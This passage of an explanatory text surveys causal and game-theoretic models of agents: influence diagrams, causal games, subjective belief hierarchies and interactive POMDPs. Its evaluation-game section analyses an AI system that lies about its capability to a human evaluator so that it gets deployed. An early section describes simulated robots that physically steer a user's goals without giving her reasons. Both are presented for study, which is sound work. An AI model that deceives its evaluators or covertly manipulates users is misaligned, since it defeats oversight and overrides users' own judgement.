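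Besch and colleagues let the user correct their robot because it often misperceives things. If the robot says that it can't open the microwave because the door is already open, the user can reply that the door is closed, and the system changes its record. If she insists that there is a cup on the table, the robot checks the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that doesn't help, it adds the cup because she says it is there. The user can overrule the robot only about the present scene. She can't teach it a new action or a new kind of object, which the researchers say often requires an expert, and her corrections don't change its model of what its actions require and do.

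Tian and colleagues also simulated robots that "know best" about something other than physics. In one simulation, a person steers an arm towards one of three trays without noticing that only one has room. In another, she wants to reach for a cup in a straight line, although the grasp is more likely to succeed from above. She understands how the arm moves, and $\theta_H$ now stands for what she wants. The robot's reward no longer includes teaching, only success at the task, as the robot judges it, and low interference.

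The robot changed her goals anyway. It pushed hard at the start until her goals matched its own, and after that it needed to help less. It did better on the task than a robot that assumed her goals were fixed, which kept working against her to little effect and ended up just carrying out her commands.

How the simulated person changes her mind matters here. In one version she applies Bayes' rule to her own goal, and takes the arm's movement as evidence of what she should want:

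$$b^{t+1}(\theta_H)\propto P\bigl(u^t\mid x^t,\theta_H\bigr)\,b^t(\theta_H)$$

Suppose she gives probability 0.8 to the left tray and 0.2 to the right one, and the arm moves in a way that is four times as likely if the right tray is the goal. She now gives each tray probability 0.5, even though the robot caused half of that movement and she has learned nothing about how full the trays are. The researchers built this susceptibility into the simulation and did not test it on people.

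Tian and colleagues remark that one could also describe her aim, to put the object somewhere suitable, as fixed and only her means as changing. On that description, the robot has steered her around a false belief without correcting it. Pushing her arm gives her only a new destination, whereas saying "the left tray is full" would have given her a reason she could check and use next time. If the robot's sensors were wrong about the tray, the same early push would lead her to go along with the mistake, and how little help she needed afterwards would look like success.

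## How can a game be described when the players hold different causal models?

The robots in the last section planned around people who were not planning around the robots. If both sides plan around each other, what each should do depends on what the other will do, and that depends on what the other thinks causes what. A description of the game therefore has to include each player's causal model, even where the models conflict.

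### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its chance variables take their values with certain probabilities, an agent chooses the values of its decision variables, and its utility variables measure how good the result is for an agent. An arrow from a variable into a decision variable is called an information link, and it means that the agent sees the value of that variable before choosing. In a diagram of Ben's evening, the wiring and the light are chance variables and the choice of control is a decision variable. No information link runs from the wiring to the decision, because Ben can't see behind the wall.

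Solving the diagram means finding the policy with the highest expected utility, given what the agent can observe. *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2013) proposes using this solution to predict other people's decisions. A modeller who assumes that someone is rational can draw that person's decision problem, solve it, and treat the decision as a chance variable that follows the solution.

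Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended the method to several agents in 2001. In a multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, each agent has its own decision and utility variables, so one agent's best policy depends on the policies of the others. A policy is a best response if no other policy would give its agent a higher expected utility, given the other agents' policies. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the rest.

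*Reasoning about causality in games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a worker who decides whether to go to university before applying for a job. The worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. The firm's automated hiring system has data on the worker's education but not their temperament, so the diagram has an information link from education to hiring and none from temperament to hiring. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and a degree costs 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 if it hires a hard-working worker, loses 2 if it hires a lazy one, and loses 1 if it rejects a hard-working one. In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the firm hires people without degrees, so workers get 5. In another, everybody goes to university because the firm hires all graduates and at most 60% of other applicants, and workers get 3.5 on average.

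### Intervening on a game

The arrows in a MAID need only record which variables depend on which. Hammond and colleagues define a causal game as a MAID whose arrows are causal whatever policies the agents adopt. Once the policies are fixed, an analyst can intervene on the game as with the gas grill. But players may hear about an intervention and change their policies.

Suppose someone sends every worker to university. If the firm doesn't know, it keeps its old policy. In the equilibrium where nobody studied, the firm could have had any policy for graduates, because it never met one. The workers' average payoff can therefore be anything from −1.5, if the firm rejects all graduates, to 3.5, if it hires them all. If the firm knows, it realises that a degree now gives no information about temperament. Hiring a random worker gains it 0.5 on average and rejecting one loses it 0.5, so it hires everyone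 and workers get 3.5. Hammond and colleagues also analyse a lottery that sends half the workers to university with the firm's knowledge. The firm again hires everyone, and workers get 4.25.

Causal games can represent both interventions that the players know about and interventions that they don't. Every variable has an extra parent, called a mechanism variable, which holds the rule that the variable follows. For a decision, this rule is the agent's policy. Arrows between mechanism variables show which other rules an agent takes into account when choosing its policy. An intervention that the players know about acts on a mechanism variable, so they can respond to it, while one that they don't know about acts only on the ordinary variable. Researchers have since used causal games to define intention and deception.

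A firm that doesn't know about the intervention has a false causal model, since it thinks workers choose their own education. But this mistake comes from outside the game. Hammond and colleagues otherwise assume that every player knows the true diagram and its probabilities. They call this a common prior assumption and leave it to others to relax.

### What a common prior rules out

Bayesian games are the usual tool for describing players who are unsure which game they are in. They typically assume a common prior, which means that all agents start from the same distribution and update it on different information. *Bayesian Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, also restricts the possible games to those with the same number of players and the same available strategies, so that only the payoffs differ.

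Ann and Ben can disagree about the lamp even if they started from a common prior. For example, both may have given the lever a probability of 0.8 before Ann looked behind the wall and saw that the button was the cause. Ben still gives the lever 0.8 because he doesn't know what she saw. But if Ben were certain that the lever was the cause, they could not have shared a prior. True information can make him certain of something false only if his prior gave the truth zero probability, and Ann could not have learned the truth from that prior either.

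Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the common prior assumption controversial. Its main attraction is convenience, because it lets an analyst treat uncertainty about the game as an opening move by chance that each player partly observes. Antos and Pfeffer, in *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games*, point out that finding equilibria takes a lot of computation even with a common prior and more without one, but that a faithful model of a real system sometimes has to omit the common prior.

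### Networks of influence diagrams

*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2014) uses a separate diagram, called a block, for each way an agent might see the game. An extra variable in a block gives the probability one agent assigns to another agent using a particular block to make its decision.

One of their examples is about two baseball managers. Alice decides whether her runner should try to steal a base, and Bob decides whether his team should guard against it. Bob is sure that the runner is slow, but he thinks there is a 0.8 probability that Alice believes the runner is fast. The network has one block for each speed, and 0.8 is the probability Bob assigns to Alice using the fast-runner block. Alice would always try to steal with a fast runner and never with a slow one, so Bob expects an attempt with probability 0.8. In fact, Alice also knows that the runner is slow, so she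 makes no attempt.

Blocks can also differ in how strongly one variable affects another. Suppose a toothpaste company knows that advertising raises the probability of high sales from 0.5 to 0.7. It also knows that after advertising, it will overestimate this probability as 0.9 and base its production on that estimate. One block contains the true probability and another contains the inflated one, so the company can account for its future causal mistake when it decides whether to advertise. To handle such mistakes, Gal and Pfeffer calculate two policies for each decision, the one that would be best given the agent's beliefs and the one the agent will actually follow.

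A Bayesian game can represent the same disagreements, but Gal and Pfeffer object that it obscures their source. Different beliefs about a chance variable become different payoffs, so a reader can't tell whether players differ in their beliefs or their preferences, as they can with separate blocks.

They also used a network to play rock-paper-scissors. Their player, Bob, has a program that predicts Alice's next move from the last four rounds. Suppose it predicts rock. Alice may play rock, or she may play scissors because she expects Bob to counter with paper. If she expects him to foresee that and play rock, she will play paper. One more step of this reasoning would bring her back to rock, so three models of Alice are enough. Bob re-estimates how likely each model is after every round. The network beat all ten of the leading programs from an earlier competition, over ten matches of 3,000 rounds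 each. But Gal and Pfeffer had switched off a feature of the competition's winning program that returned it to random play when it was losing, which would have limited its losses. The game also tests beliefs about an opponent's strategy, while both players know which move beats which.

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) describes these networks as assuming a common prior, but Gal and Pfeffer say they don't need one. The baseball example supports Gal and Pfeffer, because if the managers shared a prior, they could not be certain of opposite things about the runner, and Bob could not think it 80% likely that they disagreed in this way.

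### The evaluation game

Foxabbott and colleagues developed incomplete-information influence diagrams for players who may be wrong about the whole structure of the game, including what the other players believe. In their main example, the players are a human evaluator and an AI system.

The system's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. The system sees its capability and reports "low" or "high". The human sees both the capability and the report, then decides whether to deploy the system. The human is testing honesty, and gets 1 for deploying a system that reported truthfully, −5 for deploying one that lied, and 0 for not deploying. The system gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise.

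The system wrongly believes that the human is testing capability. In its diagram, the human sees only the report and gets 1 for deploying a system with low capability and −5 for deploying one with high capability. The diagram therefore lacks the information link from capability to the human's decision, and it wrongly makes the human's utility depend on capability. These are false causal beliefs like Ben's beliefs about the lamp, but they concern what affects another agent's choices.

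In the human's diagram, the human should deploy the system if its report is true, and the system's best response is to be honest. In the system's diagram, it can do no better than to report "low" every time. The human would learn nothing about capability from such a report, so they would expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 from deploying the system and 0 from refusing, and would deploy it. (They would refuse if the probability of high capability were above one in six.) Each diagram therefore has an equilibrium in which the human always deploys the system.

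But the human acts on one diagram and the system on the other:

| Capability | Probability | Report | Human's decision | System expects | System gets | Human gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.9 | "Low" | Deploys | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High | 0.1 | "Low" | Refuses | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The system averages 0.8 and the human 0.9, although both would have earned 1 if the system had been honest. This outcome is not an equilibrium in the human's diagram, because the system could do better by telling the truth. The human's policy isn't possible in the system's diagram, because it depends on a capability that the human cannot see in that diagram. An analyst who assumed that both players shared one of the diagrams would not have predicted the refusals.

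### Diagrams that contain beliefs about diagrams

Foxabbott and colleagues use subjective diagrams to describe both players at once. A subjective diagram $S$ consists of an ordinary MAID, $M^S$, and, for each agent $i$, a probability distribution $P_i^S$ over subjective diagrams. $P_i^S(S')$ is the probability that agent $i$ gives to $S'$ when $S$ is the true diagram. A complete model lists the agents and the subjective diagrams and specifies which diagram is true. The "true" diagram can also represent what an outside modeller believes.

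The evaluation game needs two subjective diagrams:

| Subjective diagram | What the human is testing | The human is certain of | The system is certain of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (true) | Honesty | Honesty | Capability |
| Capability | Capability | Capability | Capability |

The definition is circular, which lets two rows represent an endless belief hierarchy. Suppose we want to know what the human thinks the system thinks the human is testing. We start in the first row, because it is true. The human is certain of that row, and in it the system is certain of the second row, where the human is testing capability, so the answer is capability. Questions with more levels of belief take more steps through the same two rows. The human is right at every level, while the system thinks everyone agrees that the test is about capability. Foxabbott and colleagues contrast their framework with interactive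 partially observable Markov decision processes, an older framework for agents that model one another, because theirs also lets agents disagree about the structure of the game.

The beliefs have to meet a coherence condition:

$$P_i^S\bigl(\{S' : P_i^{S'}=P_i^S\}\bigr)=1$$

An agent assigns probability only to diagrams in which it has the beliefs it actually has. Agents therefore know their own beliefs, although those beliefs may be false. Both rows of the table meet this condition. They would not if the system were certain of "honesty" in the second row, because in the true situation it would then be certain of a diagram in which it believed something else.

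Coherence is a much weaker requirement than a common prior. For a common prior $p$ to exist, the following has to hold for every agent $i$ and every subjective diagram $S'$:

$$p(S')=\sum_{S}P_i^S(S')\,p(S)$$

In the evaluation game, the system gives the honesty diagram zero probability in both rows. The right-hand side is therefore zero for that diagram, and so is its prior probability. But a human who started from this prior could never have become certain that the test was about honesty, since evidence can't raise a probability from zero. (Taken alone, the equation permits a prior that puts everything on the capability diagram. This fails as a common prior because it gives the players' actual situation no chance of arising.)

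Foxabbott and colleagues cite a textbook result that consistent beliefs have measure zero among all possible systems of beliefs, which means roughly that beliefs picked at random would almost never fit a common prior. The result doesn't show how often real people's beliefs fit one, because people who share a world and talk to each other don't form their beliefs at random.

### The same game as a tree

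Game theorists often describe a game as a tree, called its extensive form. Each path from the root to a leaf is one way the game could go. Nodes that an agent can't tell apart form an information set, and the agent has to follow the same policy at all of them. The evaluation game's tree branches first on capability, then on the report, then on deployment, which gives eight leaves. The human decides whether to deploy at four nodes. A human who is testing honesty can tell all four apart, but for a human who is testing capability, they form two information sets of two nodes, one for each report.

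In an incomplete-information influence diagram, an information set can span different games. In both tests, the system sees its own capability and chooses between the same two reports, so it needs a single policy for them. The human's policy has to cover six information sets, four from the honesty test and two from a capability test that the human knows isn't taking place.

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that one can convert any of their models into extensive-form games (game trees) with beliefs attached, and back, without changing any agent's expected utility as calculated from that agent's own beliefs. Results about trees therefore carry over. For example, a Nash equilibrium exists if the model is finite and no agent forgets what it has seen or done. The diagrams also can't describe anything that trees with beliefs can't, but they are more compact and show directly what depends on what.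 For instance, the system's mistake about what the human sees is a missing arrow in the diagram, whereas in the tree it appears only in how the nodes are grouped.

### When Nash equilibrium predicts nothing

In these models, a Nash equilibrium requires each agent's policy to be a best response according to that agent's own beliefs. The human is certain that the test is about honesty, so their policy for a capability test doesn't affect their expected utility. Any behaviour in a capability test therefore counts as a best response, including tossing a coin to decide whether to deploy.

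But the system thinks that the capability test is real, so it considers only this imaginary behaviour. If the human would toss a coin, the system expects 0 whatever it reports, so always reporting "low" is a best response. The two policies form a Nash equilibrium, as Foxabbott and colleagues point out, although the system is then expecting the human to act irrationally. In the system's view, the human is certain of the capability diagram and would get 0.4 from deploying a system that always reports "low", but only 0.2 from tossing a coin.

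The problem goes further than their example. If the other player decides by coin toss, every policy is equally good for the system, so always reporting "high", always telling the truth and always lying are each part of some Nash equilibrium. We therefore can't use Nash equilibrium to predict what the system will report.

Bayesian equilibrium is stricter and requires each agent's policy to be a best response in every subjective diagram, including those that only the other player believes in. This would rule out the coin toss. But Foxabbott and colleagues do not use Bayesian equilibrium for their diagrams, because it applies to the stage before the agents have acquired their beliefs, and the diagrams don't represent that stage.

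### Best responses from the bottom up

Their own solution first makes the belief hierarchy finite. At the bottom, or depth 0, an agent treats everyone else's policy as fixed, so it faces an ordinary decision problem. At each higher depth, an agent has beliefs about agents whose hierarchies are shallower. The solution finds the best policy at the bottom, replaces the beliefs that led to it with that policy, and repeats the process one level up.

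For the evaluation game, Foxabbott and colleagues use a hierarchy of depth 3. They assume that the system thinks the human expects it to report truthfully:

1. In the system's diagram, a human who expects truthful reports gets 1 by deploying after "low" and would get −5 by deploying after "high". The human therefore deploys only after "low".
2. The system expects this policy. Reporting "low" gets it 1 and reporting "high" gets it −1, whatever its capability, so it always reports "low".
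3. The real human foresees this, sees the true capability, and deploys the system only when its capability is low.

This gives the outcome in the table above, and each player expects the other to act rationally given what it thinks the other believes. The coin toss can't arise because step 1 determines what the human would do in the capability test.

The result depends on the assumption at the bottom, however. The first row below is Foxabbott and colleagues' version, and the other two apply the same procedure to different starting assumptions:

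| What the system thinks the human expects | When the system thinks the human will deploy it | What the system reports | When the human actually deploys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reports | After "low" | Always "low" | When capability is low (90%) |
| False reports | After "high" | Always "high" | When capability is high (10%) |
| Random reports | Always | Either | When the report happens to be true |

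Foxabbott and colleagues defend their starting point as a natural default. This default is plausible for a human who doesn't think of the system as pursuing a goal, but rationality alone doesn't justify it. To use the method on real players, a modeller would need evidence about what those players assume when they stop thinking about each other.

The method also needs an assumption that Foxabbott and colleagues call open-mindedness. An agent must give some probability to at least one diagram in which each observation it might make could occur. Otherwise, its beliefs would give it no basis for choosing an action if it observed something it had thought impossible.

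### Where the diagrams come from

The framework takes the subjective diagrams as given and doesn't explain how an agent learns or revises them. This gap doesn't show in the evaluation game because the system reports only once. Suppose that its capability is high, it reports "low", and the human refuses to deploy it. The system had assigned this outcome probability zero, so it can't use Bayes' rule to update on it. To predict the system's report in a second round, we would have to add a rule for replacing one diagram with another.

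If the system had given the honesty test a probability of even 0.01, it could have revised its beliefs. A single refusal would have made it certain that it faced that test, because the honesty test is the only one in which the human would refuse a system that reported "low". But such a small doubt would not have prevented the first lie, because a system with high capability does better by reporting "high" only if it thinks an honesty test is more likely than a capability test. The system could also revise its beliefs only because the right diagram was already on its list. Gal and Pfeffer's rock-paper-scissors player had the same limitation, since it learned how much weight to give each model of Alice but did not invent new ones.

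Foxabbott and colleagues hope that their diagrams will help with eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows. They suggest that Richens and Everitt's theorem about robust agents could help connect a system's training to the causal model it ends up with. But the evaluation game is a worked example, not an experiment. A human in the same position would first have to find out which diagram the system was using, and the system's reports would seldom help, because its capability is low nine times in ten and in those cases it reports "low" whichever test it thinks it is taking.

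## How many levels of "she thinks that I think" are needed, and what do they cost?

Foxabbott and colleagues' solution to the evaluation game stopped at depth 3, but beliefs about beliefs have no natural stopping point. For example, when Ann pulled the lever in the lamp room to show Ben that it does nothing, the demonstration backfired because he thought she was trying to get light. He would have realised that she was teaching only if he had thought she knew he was wrong about the lever. Ann's best demonstration therefore depends on what Ben thinks she thinks he believes. Ben can interpret her choice better if he considers how she expected him to interpret it, and this reasoning can continue without end.

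Game theorists can describe the whole infinite hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs in a finite form, but designers of robots and software usually cut it off at some depth and accept the resulting errors.

### Describing the whole hierarchy with types

John Harsanyi introduced the finite description in the late 1960s. He gave each player a type, which assigns a probability to every combination of a fact and a type of the other player. Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, gives a small example, which is easier to follow with a story. Ann and Ben are bidding against each other for a lamp, and neither knows whether the other wants it a little or a lot. There are two possible types of each:

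| Type | What this type believes |
|---|---|
| Ann 1 | Ben wants the lamp a little and is Ben 1 (probability 1) |
| Ann 2 | Ben is Ben 2, and wants the lamp a little (0.3) or a lot (0.7) |
| Ben 1 | Ann wants it a little and is Ann 2 (0.5), or wants it a lot and is Ann 1 (0.5) |
| Ben 2 | Ann wants it a lot and is Ann 2 (probability 1) |

Ann 1 is sure that Ben wants the lamp only a little. She is also sure that he is Ben 1, and therefore that he thinks she is equally likely to want it a little or a lot. At the next level, she is sure that he gives probability 0.5 to her being Ann 2, who thinks he probably wants it a lot. The table's four rows determine their beliefs at every level, much as two subjective diagrams did for the evaluation game. The same kind of table would describe causal beliefs if the unknown fact were, for example, the wiring behind a wall.

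The players don't have to share a prior. Ben 1 gives probability 0.5 to facing Ann 2, but Ann 2 is certain that she isn't facing Ben 1, so Ben 1 would have probability zero under any common prior.

Types leave out incoherent hierarchies, such as one in which Ann gives one probability to Ben wanting the lamp a lot, and a different probability to the same thing when she also considers what he believes. But Siniscalchi describes a universal type space that contains every hierarchy in which the players are coherent, are certain that the other is coherent, are certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir published one of the early constructions of such a space in 1985.

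The universal type space shows that Harsanyi's description leaves out nothing important, but it doesn't determine what Ann should do. It contains uncountably many types, and there are only countably many computer programs, so most types have no corresponding program.

### A belief that nobody can hold

For beliefs without probabilities, there is a limit on what any model can include. Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, give each player a set of states. Each of Ann's states treats some of Ben's states as possible, and each of his does the same with hers. Ann *believes* a statement about Ben if it is true in every state of his that she considers possible. She *assumes* it if it is true in all those states and in no others, which makes it her strongest belief. Now consider this sentence:

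> Ann believes that Ben assumes that Ann believes that Ben's assumption is wrong.

If Ann believes that Ben's assumption is wrong, then the assumption she attributes to him is correct, so she doesn't believe that it is wrong. If she doesn't believe that it is wrong, then the assumption she attributes to him is incorrect, so she does believe that it is wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so Ann can't attribute this assumption to Ben.

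Brandenburger and Keisler call a belief model complete for a language if, for every statement about one player that the language can express and that is true in at least one state, the other player has a state that assumes it. They prove that no belief model is complete for a language that contains first-order logic. Such a language can combine "not", "and", "every" and "some" with statements about what each player considers possible. Every belief model therefore has a hole, a statement in that language about one player that could be true but that the other player can never assume.

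The theorem doesn't make nested beliefs contradictory in general or set a maximum depth. Brandenburger and Keisler show that complete models exist for some more limited languages, including one without "not". They also point out that game theorists who rely on complete models in effect restrict what the players can express. A modeller that stops at depth 2 or 3 already leaves out far more than the theorem says it must, so the theorem matters more for the foundations of game theory than for a robot.

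### Putting the other agent into the state

The best-known way to cut off the hierarchy is the interactive POMDP. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the agent can't see the state. It receives observations, keeps a probability for each possible state, and uses those probabilities to choose actions. An ordinary POMDP can include other agents only as noise in the dynamics, so an agent that uses one can't learn about them.

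Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, which first appeared in 2005, add a model of the other agent to the state. Ann's interactive state consists of the physical state $s$ and a model of Ben. The richest kind of model is again a type, which they define as

$$\theta_j=\langle b_j,\,A_j,\,\Omega_j,\,T_j,\,O_j,\,R_j,\,OC_j\rangle$$

Here $j$ is Ben, $b_j$ is his belief about the state, $A_j$ lists his possible actions and $\Omega_j$ his possible observations. $T_j$ is his dynamics, $O_j$ gives the probability of each observation, $R_j$ is his reward, and $OC_j$ is how he weighs present against future rewards. Everything except $b_j$ makes up his **frame**.

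This framework represents Ben's causal beliefs in $T_j$. If Ben thinks that pulling the lever lights the lamp nine times in ten, then 0.9 is one of the probabilities in $T_j$. Ann can consider several candidate frames at once, including one in which Ben is right about the button. She can also include simpler models in which Ben has no beliefs and, for example, pulls the lever out of habit.

The levels build up from the bottom. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats everyone else as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and about level-0 models of the other agent, a level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 models, and so on. (Numbering varies between authors. A child who passes the Sally-Anne test is at level 1 on this scheme, but at level 0 on a scheme that psychologists use.)

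Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also assume that no agent can see or directly alter another's model. Ann can change Ben's beliefs only by changing something he can observe.

### The tiger problem, step by step

Their example has two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of -100, opening the other gives 10, and listening gives -1. An agent that listens hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. When two agents play, each also hears a creak from the left, a creak from the right, or silence, which indicates with 90% accuracy which door, if any, the other agent opened. If either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door before the next turn.

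Suppose Ann is a level-1 agent who thinks the tiger is equally likely to be on either side and is certain that Ben thinks so too. She listens, and hears a growl from the left and no creak. She updates her belief as follows:

1. **She works out what Ben did.** At 50–50, opening a door is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45 to him on that turn, while listening costs 1. Ben will have listened.
2. **She works out what happened to the tiger.** Nobody opened a door, so it stayed where it was.
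3. **She considers what Ben may have heard.** A growl from the left would have raised his belief that the tiger is on the left to 0.85, and a growl from the right would have lowered it to 0.15. If the tiger is on the left, he heard it on the left with probability 0.85. The combination "tiger on the left, Ben at 0.85" therefore gets 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425, and "tiger on the left, Ben at 0.15" gets 0.075.
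4. **She takes account of what she heard herself.** A growl from the left followed by silence has a probability of 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 if it is on the right. She multiplies each combination by the matching number and rescales so that the total is 1.

| Tiger | Ben's belief in "left" | Before Ann's observation | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
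| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

Ann now gives probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the left, as she would if she were alone. Although she has no direct evidence of what Ben heard, she thinks he probably heard the growl on the left too, because the two rows where his belief is 0.85 add up to 0.745.

An agent that looks only one turn ahead will open a door when it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. Ben is only 85% sure, so he is still listening. If Ann hears the same thing again on the next turn, she will think there is a 70% chance that Ben has heard two growls from the left, which would make him 97% sure and ready to open the right-hand door. If she waits for a third growl, the tiger will probably have moved, making what she has learned about its position worthless.

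Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared this agent with one that treats Ben as noise and always expects him to open each door with probability 0.1 and listen with probability 0.8. Modelling Ben brought no benefit in a one-turn game. It helped in a two-turn game, because Ann could allow for Ben behaving differently on the last turn, and helped more in a three-turn game, where she could also track his changing beliefs. Even when she started with no idea what he believed, one round of listening let her predict that he would listen again with probability 0.966. These gains were calculated by assuming that Ben reasons as Ann's model of him does, which a real Ben might not do.

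### Whose dynamics go where

The general update has the same four steps:

$$b_i^t(s^t,\theta_j^t)=\beta\sum_{s^{t-1},\,\theta_j^{t-1}}b_i^{t-1}(s^{t-1},\theta_j^{t-1})\sum_{a_j}P(a_j\mid\theta_j^{t-1})\,T_i\,O_i\sum_{o_j}\tau_{\theta_j}\,O_j$$

Ann is $i$ and Ben is $j$. The factor $\beta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. $P(a_j\mid\theta_j^{t-1})$ is the probability of Ben's action given his type. $T_i$ is the probability of the change in the physical state, and $O_i$ and $O_j$ are the probabilities of what Ann and Ben observe. The term $\tau_{\theta_j}$ is 1 if observing $o_j$ would move Ben from his old belief to the new one, and 0 otherwise.

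Ann uses her own dynamics, $T_i$, to predict what happens to the world. She uses Ben's dynamics to predict which action he will choose and, inside $\tau$, how he will react to what he sees. She needed the same division to plan the lamp demonstration.

The sum includes only earlier types with the same frame as the new one. Ann can become more or less confident that Ben has a particular frame, but in her model his frame never changes. If she puts his belief about the lever in $T_j$, she is modelling someone who could see the lever fail repeatedly and still believe that it works. To model a Ben who learns, and whom she can therefore teach, she has to treat the wiring as part of the physical state, as an exogenous variable that he can't see. His belief about the lever is then part of $b_j$, and a pull that leaves the lamp dark lowers it from 0.8 to 0.31.

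In the tiger problem, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi avoid the issue by assuming that Ann knows everything about Ben except his belief about where the tiger is. This makes his uncertainty like Sally's. They make this assumption mainly to reduce computation.

### How the cost grows

Suppose an agent considers at most $M$ models of the other agent at each level. A level-1 agent must solve up to $M$ planning problems to predict what the other will do. A level-2 agent has up to $M$ models of a level-1 agent, and must solve up to $M$ problems for each. The number of problems at level $l$ is therefore on the order of $M^l$.

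In the table below, Ann considers ten beliefs that Ben might have about the state. In the right-hand column, she also considers that he might have any of the 25 possible causal graphs of three variables, which gives her 250 models at each level.

| Depth | Problems to solve if Ben's dynamics are known | Problems to solve if Ben may have any of 25 graphs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 250 |
| 2 | 100 | 62,500 |
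| 3 | 1,000 | 15,625,000 |

At one second per problem, reasoning to depth 3 takes about 17 minutes when the dynamics are known and about six months when they are not. Each problem is a POMDP, and POMDPs are hard to solve even for a single agent. If the game has no end, no algorithm can solve all of them exactly.

Deeply nested beliefs are hard even to write down. Ann's belief about Ben's belief about the tiger is a pair of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1, one for each place the tiger could be. A level-2 belief is a distribution over such curves. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) proves that beliefs nested two or more levels deep cannot assign a probability to every belief below them.

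*Bayes-Adaptive Interactive POMDPs* (Ng, Boakye and colleagues, 2012) drops the assumption that the agent already knows the probabilities of state changes and observations. The agent adds these probabilities to the interactive state, which makes the state larger, and learns them as it goes along. It can therefore be uncertain about dynamics as well as facts. But it still learns probabilities only for the states and actions that its designers listed.

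### Sampling and grouping

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz reduce the computation by sampling. Their interactive particle filter represents Ann's belief as a collection of particles, each a guess about the tiger's location and Ben's belief. To update the collection, the filter predicts Ben's action for each particle and splits the particle according to what he might hear. It then weights each resulting particle by the probability of what Ben would have heard times the probability of what Ann heard. In the example above, the particle "tiger on the left, Ben at 0.85" gets a weight of 0.85 × 0.765, or 0.65. Finally, the filter draws a new collection, in which particles with larger weights appear more often. If Ben has beliefs about Ann's beliefs, the filter runs another filter inside each particle.

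They compared this with a method that places a regular grid of points over the possible beliefs. The times are for one belief update in the tiger problem, on a desktop computer of the time:

| | 500 particles or grid points | 1,000 particles or grid points |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, particle filter | 0.15 s | 0.33 s |
| Level 1, grid | 22 s | 1 min 25 s |
| Level 2, particle filter | 2 min 23 s | 11 min 41 s |
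| Level 2, grid | 34 min 40 s | 77 min 3 s |

With 500 particles, the filter was about 146 times as fast as the grid at level 1 but only about 15 times as fast at level 2. Adding the second level made the filter nearly a thousand times slower, because each of the 500 particles now contained 500 of its own. A modern computer would shorten all these times, but they would still grow exponentially. In a larger problem, where a drone searched for a moving target among nine sectors, the researchers could not run the grid method at level 2.

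Another way to save work is to group models that lead to the same behaviour. On the last turn of the tiger game, a Ben who gives "left" any probability between 0.1 and 0.9 will listen, so Ann needs to consider only three kinds of Ben rather than one for every number between 0 and 1. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (2014) uses this approach for a graphical relative of interactive POMDPs. Earlier in the game, the groups have to be smaller. A Ben at 0.5 and a Ben at 0.85 will both listen now, but after one more growl from the left, only the Ben who was at 0.85 will be ready to open a door.

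Grouping can discard details of Ben's causal beliefs that Ann needs. An algorithm that only has to predict what Ben does with the lever can merge a Ben who thinks the lever works directly with one who thinks it works through a relay. But if Ann wants to explain to Ben why the lamp stays dark, she needs to know which he believes.

### Levels of reasoning in a population

With either shortcut, a modeller must still decide how many levels to include, which depends on how deeply the other agent reasons. Level-$k$ models sort players by their depth of reasoning. A level-0 player acts at random or follows an obvious rule, and a level-$k$ player plays the best response to players at level $k-1$.

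In 2004 Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published a cognitive hierarchy model, in which a player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. The proportion of players at level $k$ follows a Poisson distribution:

$$f(k;\lambda)=e^{-\lambda}\,\frac{\lambda^k}{k!}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ is the average level in the population. If it is 1.5, for example, 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and 7% at higher levels. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 or 1 and rescales those two shares to total 100%, so they expect 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1.

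The two models can recommend quite different actions. Suppose that everyone in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. Level-0 players choose at random and average 50. With $\lambda$ still at 1.5, the other levels choose as follows:

| Player's level | Guess if everyone else is exactly one level lower | Guess if everyone else is spread over the lower levels |
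|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 22 | 27 |
| 3 | 15 | 24 |
| No limit | 0 | 22 |

If the group has this mixture of levels, the average guess is about 33 and the winning number is about 22. A player who follows the level-k reasoning to its end and guesses 0 loses to people who thought much less. The average level of 1.5 is only an illustration. In practice, a modeller has to estimate it from behaviour, and the best guess depends on that estimate.

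### Guessing the other's level wrongly

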